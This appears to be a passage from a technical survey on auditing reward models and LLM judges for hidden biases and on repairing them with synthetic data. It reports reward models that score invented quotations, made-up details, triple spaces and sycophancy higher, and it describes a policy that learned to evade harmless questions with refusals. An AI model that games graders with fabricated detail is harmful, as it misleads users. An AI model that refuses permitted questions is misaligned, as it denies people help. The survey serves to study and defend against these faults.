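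They also added two rewriters from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, expecting different models to make different off-target changes. They then checked the surviving candidates by hand and removed near-duplicates and any that people would not object to. This left 17 candidates, which they tested on a third set of prompts.

For this last test, they required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. If the p-values from the three rewriters, in ascending order, are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the combined p-value is

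p = 2 · p₂

Using the middle value prevents one rewriter from producing a positive result alone. The researchers then multiplied by 17, the number of candidates, and required a result below 0.01, so the second-strongest rewriter had to reach about 0.0003. The reward model and the judge each had to pass this test.

#### Why the extra rewriters mattered

Ten of the 17 candidates passed. The 17 came from seven of the 20 topics, and the ten that passed came from five. Results for four of the candidates show what the extra rewriters contributed. Each cell gives the reward difference in points, followed by the judge's win rate for the version with the attribute:

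| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27, 0.02 | +1.20, 0.02 | +1.00, 0.02 | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.29, 0.18 | +1.24, 0.14 | +1.10, 0.08 | Yes |
| Long bullets in ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, 0.33 | +0.27, 0.18 | +0.99, 0.27 | No |
| Common mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | +1.87, 0.23 | +1.57, 0.57 | +0.12, 0.21 | Yes |

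If GPT-5-mini had been the only rewriter, long bullets would have looked like the largest bias. The effect was much smaller with the other two rewriters, so most of the 6.37 points probably came from something else that GPT-5-mini changed. The search had used only GPT-5-mini, to save money, and may have selected attributes that suited the way GPT-5-mini rewrites text. Of the three rewriters, it produced the largest reward difference for 12 of the 17 candidates.

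The last row shows a gap in the rule. The reward model clearly favoured the attribute in the rewrites by GPT-5-mini and Claude, while the judge clearly disfavoured it in those by GPT-5-mini and Grok. Each test therefore had support from two rewriters, but only GPT-5-mini's pairs showed the disagreement that defines a bias. The same is true of another attribute that passed, encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence. A stricter rule would require two rewriters to each show both effects.

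All three rewriters may have made some of the same off-target changes. To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original answer and skipped the second rewrite that would cancel such changes. They did tell the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone. As a check, they asked a language model to guess the attribute from a sample of pairs, and about 93% of its guesses were essentially right.

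Length is harder to rule out. Many of the original answers were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." In one pair, the rewriter added a sentence suggesting a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. The reward model may have rewarded that suggestion, or it may reward any refusal with something after it. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would help to distinguish these explanations.

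### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

#### Triple spaces

The search reached triple spaces in four steps, on prompts asking for the assistant's opinion of political events or figures. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led to a series of candidates about typography:

| Step | Attribute | Reward difference | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
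| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

R(A) was negative for the first two attributes, so a search that dropped every candidate with a negative R(A) would have stopped before reaching triple spaces. The figures in the table come from small batches of prompts. On the final test set, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter.

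Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for questions about conspiracy theories to −3.68 for drafts of workplace emails. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero for 11 topics and entirely below zero for seven. The simple average over the 20 topics was +0.07, so an auditor who pooled them would probably have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

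A policy might never exploit this preference, because hardly any of the sampled answers had triple spaces. The researchers acknowledge that some of the biases they found may be too far from what a policy normally writes for it to discover them in training.

#### Invented details

On another topic, questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with made-up quotations. One question was whether a newspaper had published a correction. The original answer said that it couldn't provide this information, and the rewriter added a denial from the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

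The researchers suspected that quotations were one case of a broader preference. They wrote a new attribute by hand, asking for specific invented details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which means a 93% chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the version with the invented details only 15.6% of the time.

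An automated search may therefore describe a real fault too narrowly. If a developer trained the reward model to stop rewarding uncited quotations, it might still reward other invented details. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the pairs to see whether a broader attribute fits them better. They also speculate that rewards for invented detail are one reason RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

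#### Lists on how-to questions

Before running the search, the researchers checked the method by measuring seven known format preferences. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, adding a list changed the reward by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it added 2.30 points. Bold text added 1.04 points on the how-to prompts and 0.39 on the broad mixture.

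This check did not use the judge, so it shows that the grader relies on lists but not whether it relies on them too much. Lists often suit instructions, so responses that use them may well deserve some of the 2.30 points.

### What the search can miss

The search found nothing in 13 of the 20 topics. To see whether it might be missing biases, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching rule can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They then took two copies of the same reward model, added a fixed bonus for the attribute to one copy's scores, and subtracted it from the other's. They also added random noise to both copies' scores to simulate all the other influences on a score.

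The language model proposed the planted attribute most often when many of the sampled answers had it and many did not. It did so much less often when the attribute was rare or nearly universal.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the language model sees eight answers to a prompt, and each has the attribute with probability f. The chance that the eight include both answers with it and answers without it is

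1 − f⁸ − (1 − f)⁸

If a fraction f of answers have an attribute, the chance that a group of, say, eight answers includes some with it and some without it is 99% when f is one half, 34% when f is 5% or 95%, and 8% when f is 1%. A favourite word that appears in one answer in a hundred would usually be missing from the group. Varying other candidates can partly make up for this. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers, so the search probably reached them this way.

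The language model also proposed relevant attributes when the planted bonus was very small compared with the noise, which suggests that it was partly naming familiar features of the answers, whether or not they explained the scores. Lists and headers are easy to guess, so a less obvious attribute would be a harder test. The experiment had only ten trials per condition and covered only the first proposals, so it does not measure how much the full search misses.

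The researchers also compared three ways of searching with the same total of 320 candidates: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round. The five-round search did best on a measure that adds up the reward differences of the biases found and discounts those with similar descriptions. A deeper search plausibly helps, given how triple spaces turned up, but the result could be luck because the researchers ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

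### Searches that start from single failures

Other methods start with a single comparison and look for changes that alter the result. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked. For each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, neutrality and harmlessness, GPT-4o marked the relevant words in the preferred answer, rewrote that answer to be worse on the attribute, and rewrote the other answer to be better on it. They called a rewrite that reversed the ranking a counterfactual and one that did not a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which changing it reverses the ranking.

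In one example, which involved a request to find the owner of a phone number, two reward models preferred the answer that protected the owner's privacy, apparently for different reasons. The first model's ranking reversed when GPT-4o made that answer less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The second model's ranking did not change after those edits, but it reversed when the answer became less sensitive to privacy.

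A flip rate is a rough measure of reliance, because a change reverses the ranking only if it moves the score by more than the original gap between the answers. The same one-point effect will flip more close comparisons than lopsided ones. The method also tests only the 15 attributes chosen in advance, so it could not have discovered triple spaces.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that needs no list of attributes. REFORM writes a new answer one token at a time. To find a good answer that the reward model underrates, it starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find overrated bad answers, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers towards a high reward. An answer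 counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the answer it was originally paired with.

REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than random changes or the method of Jiang and colleagues. For overrated bad answers, the results were about the same. As Pathmanathan and Huang point out, REFORM finds failures but doesn't explain them. Someone still has to work out what the failures have in common before a paired test can confirm it.

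#### From failures to named biases

*BiasScope* automates that step for LLM judges. It starts with seven known biases and has a "teacher" model write them into the worse answers of RewardBench pairs. When the judge picks one of these answers, it has to explain its verdict and then elaborate. The teacher reads the result and names further biases that might have led to the verdict. It then tests each one by writing it into the wrong answers in JudgeBench, where the right answers are known. The bias stays on the list if the judge's error rate goes up.

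This procedure found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, including a preference for new or unusual information over familiar information. Because the test uses known answers, it doesn't depend on a second judge's preferences. But it counts any increase in errors as a bias, without a significance test, so a rewrite with no real effect would be counted about half the time. The weakest judge, which was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, close to guessing, had the most biases, at 48. Those biases raised its error rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points. An average increase that large is probably not due to chance alone, but some of the 48 could easily be false alarms.

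Length may also explain much of the effect. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but they were about 30% longer. Truncating them to roughly the original length brought the error rate down to 27.9%. A Mistral judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after truncation. *BiasScope* presents the small remaining increases as evidence that length is not the key factor. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that length accounts for most of the rise, although truncation may also remove the material that misled the judge.

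### Trained explainers and internal features

The search by Wang and colleagues starts over for each topic. Another team, He and colleagues, instead trained models to name the attributes behind a reward model's choices. The models first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. Further training then favoured explanations that had passed both of the team's rewriting tests, one adding the attribute and the other removing it. On new pairs, 38–48% of the trained models' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o.

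One example concerned the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored a worked solution ending in v = 24 above a bare answer of v = 4. The trained explainer produced the hypothesis that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step working. Removing the steps lowered the first answer's score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. The explanation seems right, and in this case the reward model rewarded working that led to a wrong answer.

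From 50 scored pairs, He and colleagues derived six possible biases in this reward model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 helped select these as attributes unrelated to real quality. Relying on its judgement is a weaker check than comparing against known answers, particularly for statements of uncertainty, which are useful when they are accurate.

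*UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for simple features that predict which answer is labelled better. On RewardBench 2, it rediscovered the importance of length and formatting without being set up to look for them. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The paper notes that this could mean either that the subset has no such shortcuts or that the candidates could not express them. The search used no reward model here, so it shows what a grader could learn from such data, not what any grader has learned.

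An auditor with access to a reward model's internals can also examine them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal representation into a large number of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can interpret many of them. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of answers in different formats to locate the features that respond to formatting, then suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. *SteerRM* still requires someone to name the attribute first, as does *BiasReducer*, which works with seven attributes chosen in advance.

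*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to an open search. It found a pattern in the sparse features that distinguishes a reward model's unstable preferences from its stable ones, and an auditor could use this pattern to choose which comparisons to examine. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable internal features that raise the reward. Their first attempts were less fruitful than the search through text, but they still consider the approach worth pursuing. Even when a feature clearly raises the score, an auditor needs to describe it in words and use paired answers to test whether the description is right.

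## Graders trained or repaired with synthetic preference data

Synthetic preference data can contribute to a grader's over-reliance on an attribute, and it can also help developers remove that reliance once an audit has found it. This data consists of comparisons in which a language model wrote the answers, chose the better one, or both. It is much cheaper than human judgement, and developers can target it at a single attribute. A grader trained on it may learn too narrow an idea of what makes an answer good.

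### How a model's choices become scores

A language model that labels comparisons can give a probability instead of a plain verdict. If it gives answer A a probability q of being better than B, training adjusts the reward model to minimise

−q · ln σ(d) − (1 − q) · ln σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is smallest when σ(d) = q. The reward model therefore learns to score A about 2.2 points above B when the label is 90%, about 0.4 points above B when it is 60%, and the same as B when it is 50%.

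The reward model learns the labelling model's preferences, which may differ from people's. If the labelling model favours lists too strongly, training on more of its labels makes the reward model reproduce that bias more exactly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) corrects for this by combining a small set of human labels with a larger set of AI labels, which worked better than simply pooling the two.

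A few hundred human labels can help correct an estimate based on a model's labels. Suppose the labelling model picks the list in 80% of 20,000 comparisons. People then judge 500 of these and pick the list in 62%, while the model picked it in 79% of the same 500. Subtracting this 17-point difference from 80% gives an estimate that people would pick the list in 63% of all 20,000 comparisons. If people and the model disagreed on a quarter of the 500, the standard error of this estimate is about 2 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the small number of human judgements, so labelling another 20,000 comparisons with the model would hardly reduce it.

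### Anthropic's trait preference models

An early experiment at Anthropic produced graders that were narrow by design. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, wanted a reward model that would mark down chatbot answers expressing any of five traits: a desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. They called it a trait preference model and built it without any human comparisons:

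1. A language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions for each trait, working from a few examples. One was "Do you think it's wrong to turn an AI off without its approval?"
2. A chatbot that had been only partly trained to be helpful answered each question twice.
3. A model with 175 billion parameters read the two answers along with a written principle, and gave the probability that each answer was the better one. The researchers had written four principles per trait, and each comparison used one of them at random.
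4. The researchers trained reward models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, on the resulting comparisons, about 99,000 in all.

The principles for a single trait sometimes conflicted. For identity, one favoured the answer with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favoured the one that avoided implying a persistent identity. Such conflicts give the reward model inconsistent labels, so an auditor should read the principles before looking for subtler causes of a fault.

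The largest trait model recognised the traits much better than reward models trained on human comparisons did. It also had some success with harmful traits outside the five, such as narcissism. Most of the improvement came between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

However, as larger trait models learned to recognise the traits, they became less accurate on a broader test of 500 comparisons in which four crowd workers had all agreed on the less harmful answer. The largest trait model still did better on this test than a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness. But on a wider test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was clearly worse than a reward model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

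The questions may have contributed to the problem as much as the principles did. Kundu and colleagues relabelled the same questions and answers using general principles about what is good for humanity. The new reward models were more accurate on the broad tests, but their accuracy changed with size in a similar way. Models trained with the general principles and a wider range of questions were even better at detecting harm.

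### When the two answers are nearly the same

The model that writes the answers also affects what a grader learns. Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from chatbots of 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters, keeping the questions, principles and labelling model the same. The trait model trained on answers from the smallest chatbot consistently did best.

The researchers suggest that the smallest chatbot's two answers were more likely to differ in meaning. The largest chatbot may often have given the same answer twice in different words, leaving the labelling model to choose by sentence structure. A reward model trained on those choices could learn surface patterns unrelated to the trait. Sampling more randomly from the largest chatbot did not help, which the researchers attribute to the answers varying more in wording but not in meaning. They call the explanation tentative.

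If a reward model learned from synthetic labels to score two wordings of the same answer differently, the labelling model must have systematically preferred one wording. Had it given each answer 50%, the reward model would have learned to score them equally. An auditor can check for this preference by asking the labelling model to compare pairs of paraphrases. If its probabilities are often far from 50% and the same kind of wording keeps winning, the reward model is learning style from the labels.

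*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that uninformative labels leave a reward model relying on surface features. The researchers trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. (The paper uses different symbols for the two correlations, so they may not be strictly comparable.)

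With half the labels swapped at random, the choices contain no information about quality or length. The preference for length must have come from another source, such as the underlying language model or the training procedure. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on identical data had different value biases depending on the language model they started from. To check whether synthetic data caused a fault, an auditor can train another reward model from the same starting point on the same comparisons with shuffled labels. If the fault remains, the labels are probably not the main cause.

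### A policy that learned to refuse

Kundu and colleagues also trained policies, using the reward models based on the good of humanity rather than the trait models. One policy, whose reward model had learned only from AI-labelled comparisons, began to avoid questions after about 250 training steps, often opening with "I am not designed to". Before training, when asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school, it suggested spying and pranks. After 500 steps, it declined to discuss invisibility and listed support hotlines.

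A model trained to predict human ratings of harmfulness kept giving the evasive policy better scores during this training, and ranked it the least harmful of the three policies compared. But crowd workers found the policy less and less helpful. By the end they also ranked it lower on harmlessness, because their instructions were to penalise evasion when both answers were harmless.

A second policy did not become evasive. Its reward model was trained on the same AI-labelled comparisons plus an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness. The researchers think the lack of helpfulness data was the main cause of the first policy's refusals. That seems likely, because a refusal is unlikely to express a bad motive, and none of the first reward model's training data was included to teach it the downside of a refusal for the user.

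### Comparing narrow and broad accuracy

These results suggest a check that developers can run while training a grader on synthetic data:

1. Before training, set aside a narrow test of the target attribute and a broad set of comparisons labelled by people. Neither should overlap with the training data.
2. Save a copy of the grader at the start and at several points during training.
3. Measure the accuracy of every copy on both sets.
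4. Look for a point after which narrow accuracy keeps rising but broad accuracy falls.
5. Read the broad comparisons on which the grader went from right to wrong.

Kundu and colleagues saw the two measures diverge as they increased the size of the grader, not over the course of training. Applying the check during training extends their result, but it needs only one training run.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing reward model to detect flattery and gets these (invented) results:

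| Synthetic comparisons seen | Accuracy on flattery | Accuracy on the broad set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 78% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 69% |

The last stage of training gained five points on flattery and lost five on everything else. If the broad set has 500 comparisons, the loss could be 45 that went from right to wrong and 20 that went the other way. The standard error of the change is then

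√((65/500 − 0.05²) / 500) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so the loss is unlikely to be noise. The developer would probably do better to keep the copy from 20,000 comparisons. Training another grader on the same number of more varied comparisons would show whether the narrow data caused the loss, or whether any further training would have done the same.

The check can miss over-optimisation when the human labels also favour the attribute. If annotators often chose answers with lists, a grader that starts to overvalue lists may become more accurate on both sets. The broad set therefore needs enough cases in which the answer with more of the attribute is worse.

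### Preferences that the principles did not ask for

AI labels can also teach a grader a preference that the developer never intended and so has no narrow test for. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, looked for such preferences by making the grader's weights visible. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. A language model scored answers on each criterion and ranked the answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict the rankings.

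The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. The method scored sycophancy by comparing each answer with new answers generated after removing the user's opinion from the prompt. When the researchers changed the reward to penalise sycophancy, the policies trained on it became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training.

Another experiment used preference labels with a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted criteria reproduced much less of it.

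Inspecting the weights can reveal only preferences that the criteria describe. A grader's preference for a particular word would go unnoticed unless one of the 89 criteria captured it. The same language model scored the answers against the criteria and ranked the answers, so an error in how it evaluates answers could affect both the scores and the ranking.

### Repairing a grader with rewritten answers

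Synthetic data can also teach a grader to stop rewarding an attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons from the original training data in which neither answer had the attribute, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They kept the chosen answer as the winner and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per attribute. For the lists and jargon attributes, these examples included some ordinary conversations. Researchers call this approach counterfactual data augmentation, because the added examples show what an answer would have looked like with the attribute.

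Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew rate and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. General accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But the averages hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Change in skew rate (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
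| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The average improvement comes entirely from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration on the other three attributes rose by an average of 1.7 points, although none of those changes is distinguishable from zero. The intervals treat the measurements before and after the repair as separate samples, but both used the same pairs, so a paired calculation would probably give narrower intervals.

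The pattern makes sense because the researchers built every rewritten pair so that the answer with the attribute loses. The data therefore has no examples where the attribute is warranted. Training on it helps with jargon, which the reward models overvalued, but not with lists or agreement, which they already favoured about as often as people did.

A repair aimed at an attribute should therefore include pairs in which the better answer has that attribute. For lists, these pairs could come from how-to questions on which people preferred numbered steps.

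### Training and auditing with the same recipe

GPT-4o generated both the examples used for this repair and the pairs used to test it, following the same rewriting instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to how GPT-4o adds an attribute. When told to use jargon, it may favour certain phrases or sentence patterns. A reward model can pass the audit by scoring those patterns lower while still rewarding jargon from other writers.

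Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for jargon, and a repair reduces this to 0.7. The repair also makes the model subtract 0.5 points for GPT-4o's characteristic phrasing. In an audit that uses GPT-4o's rewrites, jargon would appear to add only 0.2 points, a fall of 80%. The fall would be only 30% if the audit used another writer's jargon without that phrasing.

This is plausible, given how much the effect of long bullets varied between rewriters in Wang and colleagues' search. Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit did have two safeguards. Double rewriting would mostly cancel a general bias against GPT-4o's editing, and the miscalibration rate used human votes. The better agreement with people on jargon and vagueness is therefore probably real for those pairs, but it is less certain to extend to the jargon in ordinary answers.

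### A length repair tested on other data

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer. They had GPT-4o-mini write variants that changed either an answer's length or its content while keeping the other the same. They then tested their repair for length bias on ordinary answers that GPT-4o-mini had not rewritten.

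The researchers classed a reference model's preference for a long answer A over a short answer B as length bias if the model usually changed its choice once the two were about the same length. This happened in 47% of comparisons. They then trained the reward model to prefer B to a shortened version of A, and to prefer original answers to versions of the same length with worse content. The final dataset had about 412,000 comparisons.

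These labels depend on the reference model correctly judging which answer is better once length no longer matters. If it judged wrongly, or if shortening an answer removed something useful, the reward model could learn to treat a good answer as a bad one.

To test the repair, they used Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, as well as RewardBench. The table shows the results for the existing reward model before and after full fine-tuning:

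| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People chose the shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench: chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench: safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

The repair removed most of the model's preference for length, but these results give no sign that a preference for better content replaced it. On ordinary chat, the model lost a real ability to pick the better answer. Kim and colleagues describe the repaired model as more balanced across categories, but tossing a coin would also give balanced scores, with 50% on every row.

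The results of training policies with the repaired grader are more favourable. On AlpacaEval, an automated comparison with a larger chatbot, a policy trained with the repaired grader won 32.6% of the time, against 28.5% for one trained with the original. Its answers were also little more than half as long. Adjusting for length widened the difference, to 37.2% against 19.0%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, since a policy trained with another length correction wrote similarly short answers and won only 11.3%. The repaired grader may have been better at comparing this policy's answers than at comparing those in the benchmarks.

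### Tie labels

Repairs aimed at one attribute leave others untouched, and can shift a grader's reliance to a different attribute. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) specified only the attributes that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, to avoid naming the unwanted ones. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of comparison to the training data.

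For the first kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five desirable attributes, then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the method places two existing answers under an unrelated question. For example, two answers about bleeding a radiator might appear under a question about the French Revolution. Neither answers that question, however long or well formatted it is, so the method labels them a tie.

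A tie is the same as a label of 50% in the formula above, and the loss becomes

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by one point and 1.13 when they differ by two, so training pushes the scores together. Before training, the researchers discarded new comparisons that an ordinary reward model already got right with confidence. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original, UltraFeedback, which has roughly 60,000 comparisons. (The paper calls UltraFeedback human preference data, but its ratings came from GPT-4.)

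The tie labels come from moving both answers to an unrelated question, which makes their difference in quality irrelevant without further rewriting. An auditor could instead ask a model to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions a tie, but the paraphrase may accidentally change the content. Some unwanted attributes also change along with quality, as when a clearer explanation is also longer.

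The reward model could learn only that off-topic answers tie, and still reward length when answers are on topic. The results suggest that it learned more than this, since every version of Crome with some kind of tie label was more robust than the version without them. Scoring paired rewrites of on-topic answers before and after training would test directly whether the model still rewards a particular attribute.

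Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on changes to wording that it had not trained on, using a reconstruction of Wu and colleagues' reWordBench. The table compares reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions:

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out comparisons | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
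| RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

The three methods perform almost equally on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, so a developer who checked only those would see little benefit from Crome. Its advantage appears on data from other sources. Crome still beat RRM when a smaller open model did the rewriting instead of Gemini. But it did worse than RRM on RewardBench's hard chat questions, scoring 65.8% to RRM's 69.2%.

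These tests show that Crome is less fragile, but not that it has stopped relying on any particular attribute. Its underlying theory also assumes that changing a desirable attribute leaves the unwanted ones unchanged, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue of real answers.

### Keeping repair data and audit data apart

Holding back a random tenth of the synthetic pairs is not enough for an audit, because the held-back pairs have the same rewriter, instructions and labels as the rest. A cleaner split separates each of these:

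- **Prompts.** All answers to a prompt should go to the same side of the split. The auditor should also search the grader's original training data for the audit prompts, since public collections often reuse each other's material.
- **Rewriters and instructions.** A model from a different developer should write the audit pairs, following instructions that someone else has written. Some audit pairs should be ordinary answers with no rewriting at all.
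- **Labels.** People or known right answers should decide which audit answer is better. If the model that labelled the repair data also labels the audit, the grader will get credit for copying its mistakes.
- **Tuning.** Developers usually try several amounts of repair data and keep the best result. They need a third set of pairs for making that choice, because an audit set that helped to select the repair will make it look better than it is.

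Scoring some pairs made with the repair recipe is still useful. In the jargon example, reliance fell by 0.8 points on GPT-4o's pairs and by 0.3 on another writer's, which suggests that 0.5 points of the apparent repair were specific to GPT-4o. If reliance does not fall even on pairs from the repair recipe, the training has failed, and changing the rewriter is unlikely to help. Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy on the comparisons where people chose the shorter answer was 24.8% afterward, almost the same as before.

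## What examples written by a model cannot show

A language model can write the prompts for an audit, edit the answers and judge them in place of people. This saves a lot of money, but it can introduce errors that don't shrink as the auditor generates more examples. Most of these errors can be corrected, though usually only in part.

### Edits that differ by direction

Double rewriting assumes that off-target changes are the same whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. This is probably true of typo correction but often isn't true of lengthening, because an easy way to add words is to add information.

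Let a be the attribute's effect on the score, and b the score of the answer without the attribute before any rewriting. Let c₊ be the average effect of the off-target changes when the rewriter adds the attribute, and c₋ their average effect when it removes it. The two rewrites then score, on average:

| Rewrite | Score |
|---|---|
| With the attribute | b + a + c₊ |
| Without the attribute | b + c₋ |

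Double rewriting subtracts the second score from the first, so its average estimate is

a + (c₊ − c₋)

The error is c₊ − c₋, which is zero if the off-target changes affect the score equally in both directions. Otherwise it has the same sign for answers that started with the attribute and those that started without it, so it shifts the ATT, ATU and ATE by the same amount. It therefore cannot cancel in the ATE as the clean-up error in a single rewrite can, because that error has opposite signs in the two groups.

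Suppose a grader ignores length but adds 0.5 points for each useful fact. The rewriter tidies every answer, which is worth 0.3 points. When lengthening, it also adds a useful fact to 80% of answers, and when shortening, it removes one from 40%. Then

- c₊ = 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7
- c₋ = 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The effect of the tidying cancels out, but the audit still shows length adding 0.6 points when its true effect is zero. A developer who adjusted the grader to remove this apparent effect would be penalising useful detail.

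The formula treats each rewrite as if only the latest instruction mattered. But the second rewrite starts from the first, so it can keep some of the added detail. When GPT-4o lengthened the answer about computer storage, it added an explanation of the drives' sizes, and the shortened version still included an explanation. Anything the two versions share cancels out, so the error may be smaller for answers that start out short.

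Sentiment can be harder to isolate than length. One answer in Reber and colleagues' published samples lists what a degree in criminal justice can do. GPT-4o made the answer negative by listing what the degree cannot do, and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again brought the score back to 0.109. Double rewriting therefore puts the effect of positive sentiment at 0.070 points, the largest among the ten samples, whose average effect is 0.020. But the negative version also makes different claims about the degree, which should affect a grader's score.

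Reber and colleagues suggest checking for leftover errors by changing the correlations in the dataset and seeing whether the estimate changes. Because c₊ − c₋ depends on the rewriter and not on the mix of answers, this check would not reveal the error derived here, and a stable estimate could still be 0.6 points too high.

A better remedy is to measure or control the side effect. The auditor can count the useful facts in both rewrites, or give the rewriter a list of facts that both versions must contain. Neither method catches side effects that the auditor didn't anticipate. For some attributes, the side effect may also be inseparable from the attribute itself. For example, it is hard to make a true and favourable statement negative without changing what it claims.

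Checking that an edit looks minimal is not enough. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, points out that explanations based on model-written edits do well when human-written edits are the reference, because people and models both change as little text as possible. The same explanations failed when the reference texts came from a known process for generating the data. A minimal edit is still the right aim for measuring reliance. The criticism matters more when an auditor wants to predict a policy's behaviour, because a policy that learns to write longer answers will probably change their content as well.

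### The style of the rewriter

Even a rewriter that follows its instructions perfectly uses its own phrasing, and the grader may like or dislike that phrasing. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the styles of particular language models. For each language model m, they first measured how predictable an answer y to a prompt x was:

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

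Some text is predictable to every model, so they subtracted the median of the same measure for the other nine models in a panel of ten. A positive difference means the answer is more typical of model m than of the rest. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the reward for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, drawn from a dataset of answers by 24 language models.

| Reward model | Average size of correlation | With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With its own base model |
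|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not in the panel |

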